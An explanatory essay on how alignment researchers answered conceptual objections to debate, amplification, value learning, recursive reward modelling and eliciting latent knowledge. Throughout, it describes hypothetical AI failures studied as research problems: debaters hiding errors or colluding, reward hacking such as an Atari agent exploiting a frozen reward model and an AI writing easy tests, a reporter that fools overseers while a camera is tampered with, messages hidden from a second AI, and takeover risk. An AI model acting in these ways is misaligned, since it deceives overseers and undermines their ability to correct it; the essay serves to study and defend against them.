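# How empirical AI alignment groups responded to conceptual counterexamples against their methods

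## Debate, amplification and value learning, and what counts as a counterexample

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as their builders and users intend. Much of it concerns training, in which a machine-learning system improves by following a signal, such as a label or a score, that marks some answers as better than others. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei sorted tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can judge whether a car drives well. But nobody can reliably score a design for a city's transit system on sight, and waiting ten years to see how it performs is too slow for training. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided.

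Debate, amplification and value learning took their modern form between 2016 and 2018. For each method, people described cases in which it would fail, usually before anyone had trained a system capable of failing in that way. The groups building the methods could abandon them, repair them, claim less for them, or continue unchanged. Telling these responses apart requires some care and an understanding of the methods.

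### The three methods

In debate, two AI systems argue before a weaker judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates this with the question of where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska. The other, Bob, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until they reach a statement that the human judge can evaluate, and training rewards the winner and penalises the loser. The judge sees only the single line of argument that two strong debaters chose to contest, not a full list of considerations. The hope is that, after enough training, a debater can win only by opening with the best answer, so the debate no longer needs to be held.

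The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, with the human judge modeled as a fast (polynomial-time) algorithm H. Given only a question q, H can settle only easy problems. If an AI supplies a piece of evidence x for H to check, the pair can settle any question of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts", which is the class NP. Adding an opponent who may answer with any y changes the form to "there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts", and each further exchange adds another layer. When the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy. They base the method on the claim that it is harder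 to lie than to refute a lie, and they say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

Amplification starts from the same kind of question. Beth Barnes, who ran debate trials at OpenAI, explained it to Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, using the holiday example. The traveller splits the question into smaller ones (which climates do I like, what do the flights cost, is my passport ready), gives each to a copy of an AI assistant, and combines the answers. A person working with several copies of the assistant should do somewhat better than the assistant alone, so the assistant is trained to give the team's answer by itself, in one step. The improved assistant then joins a new team, and the cycle repeats. At first the assistant answers at random, and the team does no better than the person alone. The assistant learns the simplest answers first, which lets the person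 handle slightly harder questions, and so on. The idealised limit of this process is called HCH, in which a person can consult copies of themselves, who can do the same, without end.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) states two assumptions behind the method, that people can break a task into smaller components and that they can do the smallest ones, such as telling whether one line in a computer's log file looks suspicious. The first experiments tested neither assumption. Christiano and colleagues used five toy tasks, including finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, and wrote a program to split up the tasks in place of a person. The system trained by amplification learned almost as fast as one trained directly on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while direct training needed tens of millions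 of solved questions. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that these results did not show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

Value learning has a machine infer what people want from their behaviour or feedback and act on the inference. Its older form, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for the reward function (a numerical score for outcomes) that a person's behaviour would maximise. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) opens with two flaws in this approach. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning may learn to want coffee for itself, which is easy to fix by giving it the aim of serving the person. The second, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes the person acts efficiently, and someone who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor teacher.

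Their remedy is the assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person observes. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it as the person acts. In one of their examples, the person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51, and the robot starts with all values of θ equally likely. A person who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that this person favours staples, probably by a wide margin, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, and the robot infers that the person values the two almost equally, the person gives up 0.02 but the robot's 50 of each are worth 50. Teaching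 the robot therefore produces a higher total reward, and neither player needs a separate instruction to teach or to learn.

Researchers have also tested value learning with people. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a cooking task in which participants succeeded more often with an assistance-game robot than with one that used the older method, and they broadly preferred the assistance-game robot. One participant chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes quickly, much as the theory predicts. All such work depends on some assumption about how behaviour relates to goals.

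### Who worked on them

OpenAI's early safety team produced both debate and amplification, and Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote both founding papers. Ought, a non-profit on whose board Christiano sat, worked on the assumption behind amplification. Christiano told Filan in a separate interview that Ought named this assumption the factored cognition hypothesis, which holds that arbitrarily complex tasks can be broken into simpler pieces, though doing them this way may take a lot of time. The assistance game came from the University of California, Berkeley, where Stuart Russell, who co-developed it, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in 2016. CHAI's researchers also asked whether a machine uncertain of its goal would let people switch it off.

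Debate later spread beyond OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, its first proponent, moved to DeepMind and then to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and theoretical work on debate continued at both. At New York University, Sam Bowman and Julian Michael studied debate experimentally. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman called his agenda a fork of a longer line of ideas that includes the 2018 paper. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael described the aim as giving good feedback on work that the evaluator could neither do nor check. The Australian AI Safety Institute, which is separate from the UK institute, collaborated on *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026).

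### Conceptual counterexamples and failed experiments

A conceptual counterexample is a described case, an argument or a theorem showing that a method can fail. Unlike someone reporting a failed experiment, the person offering it has not observed the failure in a trained system.

In 2019 OpenAI's debate team had people play the debaters and argue over physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the target as judges picking the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide. The early free-form debates did not work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of their case. The team treated this as a finding about particular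 people under particular rules. It changed the rules so that each round focused on one disputed claim, and ran more debates.

A conceptual counterexample does not rest on experimental data, so rerunning an experiment cannot refute it. It also does not depend on how capable current models are, which appeals to people worried about future systems. However, it does not show how often the failure would occur, or whether training would ever lead a system into it. It usually challenges the assumption the method depends on, for example that lies are easier to refute than to tell, that people can divide hard tasks, or that behaviour reveals goals.

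Many counterexamples are informal thought experiments. In a comment on Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021), the alignment researcher Rohin Shah recalled an early one against amplification, in which the task is to translate between two languages but everyone available to help speaks only one of them. A translator knows which phrases match from long exposure to both languages, and it is hard to see which smaller questions would recover that knowledge if put to people without that exposure. Whether such a case matters depends on a judgement about how plausible it is, and on whether anyone needs the method for tasks of that kind.

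Other counterexamples are theorems. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person's behaviour as the joint product of a goal and a way of planning, which may be irrational. They prove that for any behaviour and any goal, some way of planning connects the two, so behaviour alone cannot identify the goal. Anyone who rejects a theorem's conclusion has to dispute its premises. This theorem supposes that the machine starts with no assumptions about how people plan. Researchers who build such assumptions into a value-learning system have to defend those assumptions instead.

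The most influential objection to debate grew out of trials with people. *Debate update* reports that while testing their revised rules, Barnes and Christiano noticed that a dishonest debater could often hide an error in a long argument where neither side could find it. They extended the concern to AI debaters by reasoning. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" the effect even with people, but had built a number of such arguments, looked them over and found them worrying. The objection therefore belongs with the conceptual counterexamples, though it draws more on observation than the translation case does.

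### Four outcomes and the evidence for them

A method is abandoned when the group stops working on it, patched when the group changes it to meet the criticism, and narrowed when the group claims less for it. A criticism is unanswered when the group continues the work without replying. These labels need different kinds of evidence.

Calling a method abandoned requires a dated statement from the group that the work has stopped, preferably with a reason. One researcher's departure is not enough. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that she no longer worked on debate, but *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which has one author at Google DeepMind, presents a new debate protocol.

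A patch to debate would appear as a change in its rules. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) name the hidden-error problem and change one debater's job to address it. Instead of having to find the flaw in an opponent's argument, that debater now only assigns a probability to each part of the argument. A named objection together with a changed protocol is about as good as evidence of a patch gets, though it doesn't settle whether the patch succeeds.

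Recognizing narrowing requires comparing an earlier claim with a later one. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify anything supported by an argument whose every step a person could understand, even if the whole argument was far too long to read. They later called this hope "overly optimistic" and limited their trust, roughly, to conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify. A group can also narrow a claim by making it conditional. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from AISI, outlines how a developer might argue that a system is safe, and it lists the absence of such hidden-error arguments among the assumptions the case requires. The 2025 protocol is a patch, but it also narrows the claim because it is useful only where arguments have stability, meaning that tiny errors in the probabilities of their parts do not change their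 conclusions.

"Unanswered" is the hardest label to justify, because the evidence for it is the absence of a published reply. At a minimum, it requires later papers by the same group, on the same method, that reach the point where the objection applies and offer no reply. Merely citing the objection doesn't count as a reply, and neither does an experiment that measures something else. In the cooking trial, for example, one robot helped people more than another did, but that result leaves open whether behaviour alone can determine a person's goals. Even when later papers offer no reply, the group may have discussed the objection at length in private.

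None of these labels establishes a cause. A group may change course soon after a criticism because a key person left, money ran out, or better models made another project attractive. Christiano, for example, worked on amplification at OpenAI, then left and returned to theory. He wrote in the comments on *My research methodology* that he had put theory aside to help get applied work going and was going back for a variety of reasons, none of them a discovery that the algorithms were not ready. Without that explanation, an outsider could take the move for a verdict on the method. A causal claim needs more evidence than timing, ideally a statement from the people involved that ties the change to the criticism.

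### Critics and builders

The theorists who objected to these methods and the experimenters who developed them were often the same people. Christiano devised amplification, helped to devise debate, and co-wrote the best-known objection to debate. In that objection, Barnes and Christiano credit Irving and others with raising the general problem several years earlier. The Berkeley group introduced the assistance game by listing faults in its predecessor. Builders of one method also criticised others. Christiano and colleagues dismissed the model of human thinking that inverse reinforcement learning needs as "not identifiable", because nobody ever observes what people truly prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann, who did their work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, were closer to being outside critics.

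These researchers differ in the standard they work to. *My research methodology* describes a cycle in which Christiano proposes an algorithm, looks for any plausible story in which it goes badly wrong, and improves or replaces the algorithm if he finds one. Barnes and colleagues also worked in a cycle, but they used debates between real people. They held debates, checked whether the judges got the answer right, stated any failure precisely, and redesigned the rules. Christiano took part in both. He told Filan that he had spent years mostly writing code and that he now stared at whiteboards.

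## Three views of how the groups responded

Researchers who followed these exchanges disagree about how to interpret them. Some think the criticism worked, because the groups building the methods found the flaws themselves and acted on them. Others think the groups left the central objections unanswered and worked on easier, related problems. Several people at AI companies think the objections were never a good reason to stop work, because they concern extreme cases. These views come mostly from arguments about alignment research in general, and none was written as a history of debate, amplification or value learning, so applying them to those three methods takes some inference.

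### Criticism worked

Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jonah Brown-Cohen treat the search for failures as a normal part of designing an algorithm. Their best example is debate, whose own developers raised the hidden-error objection and designed the protocol meant to answer it.

Christiano explained the attitude behind this in 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He said that if you generate algorithm problems at random, many are impossible, many of the rest can be solved in a year, and many of those left over can be solved in ten or a hundred years. A few failed attempts are therefore little evidence of how hard a problem is. His main critics were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had worked on alignment for far longer than the AI companies. He recalled obstacles that MIRI would have defended as hard obstructions, and said that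 after more thought he had found things to try. An obstacle might still exist, but it was no longer so obvious where. He estimated at least a one-in-three chance of solving alignment in advance, on paper.

He was not attached to the existing version of amplification, and doubted that the algorithm people eventually used would look anything like the pseudocode they could write for it at the time. On this view, dropping a version of the method can be a sign that the research is going well, so the number of abandoned methods does not count against his position.

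Irving's view is about how the rules of a game are designed. In June 2026 he and Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast discussed an old comparison of his between aligning a superintelligence and restraining Lyndon Johnson. As Senate majority leader, Johnson could choose when to hold a vote, so he sat in the chamber and waited until the absences favoured him. Irving blames badly designed rules. An equally able rival could have pointed out the trick, and the Senate could then have changed the rule. People who design a training process can choose the rules from the start, and he thinks that gives them a real chance of getting it right.

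He also values negative results. A proof that some approach faces a fundamental obstacle could justify slowing down, moving effort elsewhere, or ruling out an unsafe training procedure. Resolution, the non-profit he co-founded, plans to look for such results using mathematics and scaled-down experiments.

If this view is right, the builders' own papers should contain early objections, followed by new protocols that name those objections. Groups that did not repair a method should turn out to have dropped it or claimed less for it.

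Its weak point is that the same few people find the flaw, design the repair and decide whether the repair is good enough. They may have moved the difficulty somewhere less visible. Christiano told AI Impacts that MIRI had made this complaint about amplification, saying it only pushed the core difficulty around. He disagreed with MIRI about what the core difficulty was, and he wanted more support for "deep reasons" why a plausible approach must fail. He granted that MIRI had pointed to something he still needed to establish. He also took some of the blame for MIRI's failure to engage with his hopes for the method, because he had not stated them clearly enough.

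### The central objections were left standing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, gave the bleakest account in 2022, in a list of 43 numbered arguments called "AGI Ruin". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's. His main argument is roughly that developers can safely train and test only systems too weak to kill everyone, and must then rely on good behaviour carrying over to systems that are strong enough to do so. He expects some problems to appear first in those stronger systems, where a bad enough failure would leave nobody to try again. Experiments on weak systems could therefore go well for years without revealing a fatal problem.

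Two items on the list apply directly to the methods discussed here. People who rate an AI's answers make systematic errors, so a machine that learns perfectly from their feedback learns the errors too, which is a problem for value learning. Sufficiently intelligent AIs that people set against each other may cooperate instead, which would make debate fail. Yudkowsky also thought researchers would avoid such problems because they gravitate to questions on which they can appear to succeed and publish.

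His colleague Nate Soares went through the field's plans one by one that same year. Soares expects a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities suddenly generalise to many new domains but its good behaviour does not. He compares this to evolution, which shaped people to leave descendants, yet once people became generally intelligent they invented birth control. He asks how each plan would keep a system aimed at any goal at all through such a change. He thinks no one can yet build even a machine that only has to make as much diamond as possible, though diamond is just carbon atoms in a certain lattice.

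Soares found that, by that test, most plans did not address the problem. Owen Cotton-Barratt and others had proposed training AIs to be truthful. Soares objected that truth is far harder to define than diamond, so the proposal assumes a solution to the problem it should be solving. Cotton-Barratt replied in the comments that the truthfulness work was never meant to solve the hard part, but that it might build useful institutions and attract talented people. He accepted that Soares could berate him for not working on the hard part, which he said he did not yet see clearly, but not for missing the point.

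Soares responded at greater length to eliciting latent knowledge, a problem Christiano took up after amplification. The idea is to train a second system to report what the first one knows, including any plan to deceive. Soares saw two ways this could fail. The first system might gain new abilities by some route other than training, much as human technology accumulated through culture rather than genes, and further training might then not correct it. Or the second system might become unable to understand the first one's concepts. If it could still understand them, people would need some way to keep the second system honest too.

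Stuart Armstrong had the agenda closest to value learning. He had also co-authored one of the best-known objections to it, the theorem that behaviour alone cannot identify a person's goals. By 2022 he and Rebecca Gorman were working on image classifiers. Suppose a classifier is trained on faces that each carry a word matching the expression. If it is later shown a smiling face with SAD written on it, it should detect that the training labels could have referred to either the expression or the word, and ask which was meant. Soares thought this was worth building but would do little to help aim an AGI at anything. Armstrong replied that, after many years, he no longer expected the key insights to come from philosophy or mathematics, which he thought had gone as far as they could, at least for now. He expected practical experiments to produce the next theory.

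Soares was kinder to John Wentworth, who suspects that the world determines which concepts are useful, so that people could learn to recognise the concepts inside an alien mind. Soares doubted this but said it was aimed at the real problem. He then had an imaginary Wentworth admit to spending most of his time on something else. Soares predicted "death by problem not assailed". He counted at least nine approaches that assumed the hard problem away or tried to avoid it, about two that might add a little safety, one or two that could help if they succeeded far beyond his expectations, and three MIRI-supported approaches that were working on some part of the problem.

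Soares warned that he had invented most of the dialogues in the survey and that most of the people in them had not checked his account. He did not discuss debate or amplification, but extending his complaint to them gives fairly clear predictions. Later papers would mention the hard objection without answering it, researchers would run experiments where the feared failure cannot occur, and repairs would fix something narrower than what the critics described.

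It is hard to say what would count against this view. Soares wrote that his model does not predict that people will get much more advance evidence than they already have, so a run of successful experiments would not contradict it. He and Yudkowsky care most about whether good behaviour survives a large jump in ability, whereas the researchers who developed debate were trying to stop a debater from hiding an error in a long argument. They could therefore have fully answered their own objection without answering Yudkowsky's.

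### The replies to "AGI Ruin"

Christiano answered within weeks and conceded a good deal. He opens *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) by agreeing that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, perhaps soon and without any prior consensus that the danger is real. He also accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but his first disagreement is that they can learn from experiments and failures before it. He also disputes that competing AIs would simply team up. He argues that designers do not have to rely on the AIs wanting to compete, because training can keep selecting for systems that raise good objections to each other's proposals.

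Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team then commented anonymously on every item in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, which Victoria Krakovna posted in August 2022. They largely agreed that some problems appear only in dangerous settings and that training a system on a goal does not guarantee it will pursue that goal. They mostly disagreed that survival requires a written plan, or that one small group must use an AGI for a single decisive act. They were split on whether the field was working on the problems that matter, and two said they could not judge.

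The respondents also disagreed about debate. One thought that combining debate with interpretability (the study of the inner workings of trained networks) might give people a system that was safe to train and powerful enough to matter. Another found it hard to imagine very intelligent AIs "playing any game we intend". A third said the argument about AIs cooperating was wrong if Yudkowsky meant it to cover debate, and cited Christiano. On human raters' errors, one respondent hoped for an oversight process smarter than the model, so that the model could not easily exploit the errors that remained. Debate and amplification are supposed to provide that process, so this reply holds only if those methods succeed.

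The team wrote that its survey would have been better with two scores instead of one, because people often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much risk followed from it. Much of the disagreement between the laboratories and their critics is of this kind.

### The objections deserved limited weight

Rohin Shah, who leads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, accepts many of the worries as possibilities. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he said that no argument he had seen showed that catastrophe was the default outcome, though several made it plausible enough to justify his choice of career. He agrees with one of these arguments that training could quite easily teach an AI to deceive by accident. But companies reward AIs over tasks that last a week or a month at most, so he would expect such a system to cheat for a high score within that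 time. Wanting to take over the world requires a much longer-range goal. Shah cannot rule out that the short-range habit would develop into such a goal, but he sees no reason to predict it.

His team plans on this basis. It assumes that AI progress is fairly smooth relative to the computing power and labour that go into it, and it usually prepares for problems three months to five years away. He told 80,000 Hours that it would be "sheer hubris" to claim that anyone had found every problem of superintelligence ahead of time. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, has long made the related argument that people need to align only a system good enough to help with alignment research, which can then help them align the next one.

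Shah's team deliberately did not act on some criticisms. Outside researchers spent years showing that users could trick chatbots into breaking their rules, and concluded that companies were bad at alignment. Shah said his company had not tried to prevent this because the models could not yet do much harm. Once they could, the company began working on prevention, and it now welcomes research on defences.

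Another of his examples concerns the old theoretical worry that an AI will cheat in ways its overseer cannot detect. Debate is meant to help the overseer detect cheating, while a method his team calls myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval is meant to remove the reward for it. Suppose an AI writes tests for a program and then writes the program. In ordinary training, the reward for passing the tests also reinforces the way the AI wrote them, so it learns to write easy ones. Under the team's method, an overseer scores the tests by how useful they look for the next step, and scores the program separately. The AI then gets no extra reward for writing easy tests, even if nobody notices the trick. The drawback is that it also gets no reward for a brilliant step that the overseer fails to appreciate. Shah called the idea very old and said the contribution was to show that it works with existing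 language models.

On this view, long silences after an objection are to be expected. A group should work on the problem when models come close to the case described in the objection, and until then use the method where it helps.

That depends on recognising when the case has arrived. Shah does not treat good behaviour in current systems as much evidence about future ones, because when he spoke, there were not yet any systems of the kind that first worried him, whose arguments people would struggle to follow. Yudkowsky is harsher about relying on past success. *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* features a spokesman for a Ponzi scheme who tells investors to ignore elaborate theories, since everyone who has invested has received 144% of their money back after two years. The best-known objection to debate grew out of trials with people, so it is not obviously about an extreme case.

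### Who has shifted

Christiano has become much more worried. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that alignment failures might reduce the future's expected value by about 10%, a figure he described as made up. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. According to 80,000 Hours, he used recent evidence to argue there that AI would probably improve much faster in 2027 and 2028 as it automated AI research. Forbes Australia's *Sock puppets* (November 2026) quoted him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

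He also seems less confident that takeoff will be gradual. He counts a takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, and he once put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30%. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* reported a recent conversation in which he put the chance of a slow takeoff at only 40%. This doesn't contradict his belief in looking for failures and fixing them, but a faster takeoff would leave less time to do so.

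Irving told Reed that superintelligence could arrive in two or three years. He described the companies' plans as a mixture of training models to have good character, scalable oversight and close monitoring. He said the mixture could work, but nobody has a strong argument that it will. He expects a "phase shift" once models surpass people, and all the evidence so far comes from before it. He remembers a DeepMind model that had learned to answer factual questions without racism. After the team also trained it on poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. His view of the value of present evidence is close to Soares's, but it is not a recent change. He and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, were already disagreeing about it at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019.

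Yudkowsky and Soares have not softened their position, and called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Max Harms made a similar complaint in 80,000 Hours' *why teaching AI right from wrong could get everyone killed* (2026). He thinks an AGI is safe only if it has no values of its own and defers entirely to its operators, and says no AI company is working on one.

Shah's view has barely changed. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he was already confident that AI researchers would fix problems as they came up.

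### Where the views part

Some of this disagreement is about how dangerous AI is, which the history of three research methods cannot settle. Four narrower questions are easier to answer.

- Is one imagined failure enough to reject a method? Christiano's own research practice says yes, if the story is plausible and ends badly enough. Shah wants a reason to think the failure likely, or at least close. Yudkowsky thinks that waiting for such a reason could be fatal.

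- Do the repairs meet the original objection? A new protocol may defeat the exact trick that prompted it and still depend on an assumption that the critic would reject.

- Did the experiments test the disputed point? An experiment can show that a method helps people today without creating the conditions under which the critics expect it to fail. Shah and Soares could both accept such a result and draw opposite lessons from it.

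- Did argument cause the changes of direction? DeepMind's survey shows how hard this is to establish. The team listed work that Yudkowsky's arguments might imply, and Krakovna later wrote that it was doing basically all of it. But one entry on the list was to "continue and expand" research on interpretability and on rewarding an AI's steps instead of its results, which the team had begun before it ran the survey.

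## Whether one imagined failure is enough to reject a method

Christiano holds methods to a worst-case standard. He rejects a method if there is a single plausible story in which it leads to catastrophe, however unlikely that story is. *My research methodology* describes the catastrophe as an AI that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He also rejects methods that would leave a safe AI uncompetitive with an unsafe one.

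When Shah asked Christiano how he decides that a story of failure is good enough to send him back to designing, Christiano answered that he treats it as plausible until someone shows otherwise. Some stories turn out to be implausible. He once imagined an AI that predicts video by simulating the world atom by atom, and so never needs the everyday concepts that its overseers would want to ask about. He then noticed that the simulation would have to include the computer running it, which is impossible. But a similar story, about an AI whose model of the world is less detailed and still alien to people, held up under the same scrutiny, so he went back to work on the method.

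He works this way partly because it is fast. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail often takes less time than finding out how it behaves, and he can use simple, extreme cases that are easy to reason about. An algorithm for which he could find no such failure would also have a good chance of working whatever future AI looks like. In 2021 he put the odds of finding such an algorithm at 25% to 50%. If he failed, he still expected to learn of some simple situations in which misalignment looks unavoidable.

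Many people told him that the task was impossible because any algorithm must fail under some conditions. He would agree about bridges, and sees no reason anyone should be able to design one that stands in the worst case. But he expects a well-written program to unzip a malicious file without letting it record his keystrokes, whatever the facts about compression turn out to be. He says his intuition is that an AI that schemes against its makers is a similar, avoidable design mistake. He also gave roughly even odds that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only empirical work would matter, so he wanted theoretical and empirical work to go on in parallel.

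### The contest on eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano's research organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), applied the standard to a problem it considers central to alignment. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI guarding a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the AI picks a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The two forecasts look the same to a person, but the predictor could hardly have forecast the picture without somehow representing the trick.

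ARC wanted to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand. A reporter could match all of those answers by translating the predictor's internal information into human terms, which would make it a "direct translator". It could match them equally well as a "human simulator", by predicting what a person watching the video would believe. The human simulator reports that the diamond is safe whenever the video would fool a person, and nothing in the training data distinguishes it from the direct translator. If the people labelling the data make mistakes, training favours the simulator because it reproduces those mistakes.

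Christiano, Cotra and Xu looked for a remedy by playing a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a world where the method produces a bad reporter. To win, the breaker has to argue that the AI understood the question, gave a plainly wrong answer and knew better. The builder may reply that this world is impossible, but not that it is unlikely.

Debate and amplification both fail in this game. Christiano and colleagues supposed that these methods work perfectly and give people honest AI assistants. Even then, ordinary training might pick up some facts using far less computation than any assistant would need to explain them, just as a network that predicts how a protein folds might need much less computation than one that can also explain why. People would not notice if an AI used such a fact to tamper with the camera.

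In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to submit proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A proposal earned a prize if ARC thought it overcame every counterexample listed so far. Entrants did not have to train anything, and working most of the time was not enough to win. ARC grouped about 90% of the proposals by the counterexample that defeated them.

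One family of proposals starts from two situations that look identical on camera, but in one the diamond is safe and in the other a thief has taken it. The direct translator gives different answers in the two situations, while the human simulator gives the same answer because it relies only on what a person would see. Entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state.

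ARC replied that a bad reporter could vary its answers too. It could use the predictor's internal state as a random seed (a number that a program uses to make arbitrary choices) to pick one of the many possible worlds that fit the video, then answer as if that world were real. Its answers would change with the internal state, as the reward requires, but would have no connection to what happened to the diamond. If imitating a person is much simpler than translating, it remains simpler with this step added, so training could still produce the bad reporter. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best entries in the family received only honourable mentions.

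Other entrants tried to rescue the idea by rewarding answers that a second AI could use for some task, since random answers should be hard to use. ARC objected that the reporter could hide messages to that AI in its choice of words. When some entrants restricted the wording, ARC answered that the reporter could instead hide messages in details of the world that the video leaves open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon. ARC conceded that this required a further pessimistic assumption, and it paid prizes to the proposals that forced it to make one. So even under the worst-case standard, ARC considered how much a failure story had to assume.

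ARC also gave prizes for proposals to compress the predictor's state, so that the reporter would have enough information to answer questions but too little to work out what a person would believe. ARC was not sure that its counterexample to these proposals was computationally feasible. In practice, it expected such a system to translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others. ARC took this as a reason to keep looking, though an engineer might have been encouraged enough to build one.

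Rejecting a method this way does not mean people should stop using it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* itself suggested that even some of the simplest approaches would have a role in a practical attempt at alignment. It also predicted significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

That November the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* set out a new approach. ARC hoped to understand why a model normally makes its predictions, and then to flag any prediction it makes for a different reason. In 2026 an ARC researcher wrote, in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, that nobody had turned this hope into a precise conjecture and that it was "mostly on the back burner". By then ARC was trying to estimate from a network's weights how often the network would do something catastrophic.

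The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still plans for the worst case. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a finished program so thoroughly that studying it reveals nothing beyond its outputs, so ARC intends to watch networks while they train. David Matolcsi, who spent more than a year at ARC, explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he came to doubt the programme, and ARC's own *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends his posts. After nearly five years, ARC has not found a worst-case solution or proved that none exists.

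### Accepting failures that may come late

Researchers with a different standard proposed recursive reward modelling. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) begins with ordinary reward modelling, in which a person gives feedback on an AI's results, a second model learns to predict that feedback, and the AI trains on the predictions. When the results become too hard for a person to judge alone, AIs already trained on easier tasks help the person judge them. For example, a person training an AI to write a fantasy novel could use assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. An AI trained this way can then help train a more capable one.

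The method assumes that for many tasks people can judge a result more easily than they can produce it. Leike and colleagues themselves name yes-or-no questions as an exception. They answer that the user can also ask for an explanation, which is typically easier to check than to produce. A breaker in ARC's game would look for cases where the explanation is not easier to check. Leike and colleagues needed the assumption to hold only for many tasks, so for them the exception was a limit of the method.

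Leike and colleagues acknowledged larger problems. Small errors by one assistant might grow into larger errors in the next AI. The AI might also find unintended ways to earn reward, which they called possibly the greatest weakness of the approach. In one Atari game, an AI had already learned to exploit the reward model after researchers froze it, and its predicted score rose while its real score collapsed. Leike and colleagues took this as a reason to keep collecting feedback throughout training, and pointed to other games and simulated movement tasks in which learned rewards had worked.

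Leike and colleagues observed that physicists have not unified gravity with the other forces, but know enough to fly to the Moon. They likewise wanted a "minimal viable product", and enough confidence to say that new systems are more aligned than current ones. They did not guarantee success, but they hoped the method would continue to work for AI with superhuman abilities.

Christiano thinks there are fairly clear situations in which recursive reward modelling would break down. Because people judge actions after seeing the results, the AI can act on reasoning that nobody could have followed beforehand, and a group of weaker AIs then has to keep a stronger one in check. But he finds it quite plausible that this would go wrong only long after AI had changed the world. He won't rely on that possibility in his own research, and calls this a methodological choice. He says most people care more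 about whether their algorithm works in the real world than about whether it fails in some possible case.

There is a good argument for their preference. If Leike is right that AIs can help with alignment research, dropping a method early because of a case that may never arise would lose that help. Companies are also unlikely to stop training AI while theorists search for a better method, so if they reject an imperfect one, they may use a worse one instead.

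But nobody knows when the failure would come. Christiano and colleagues fear that a method that works for human-level AI could break soon afterwards, with no clear warning and too little time to devise another. Anyone who accepts a method because its failure seems far off is relying on an estimate of when it will fail. If AI progress speeds up, as Christiano now expects, a method that seemed likely to last ten years may have to handle ten years' worth of progress in much less time.

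### What experimenters did with the problem

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) worked on a problem very similar to ARC's but openly set aside the worst-case standard. They wrote that ARC's problem was theoretical, while theirs was empirical and they could make progress on it with current models.

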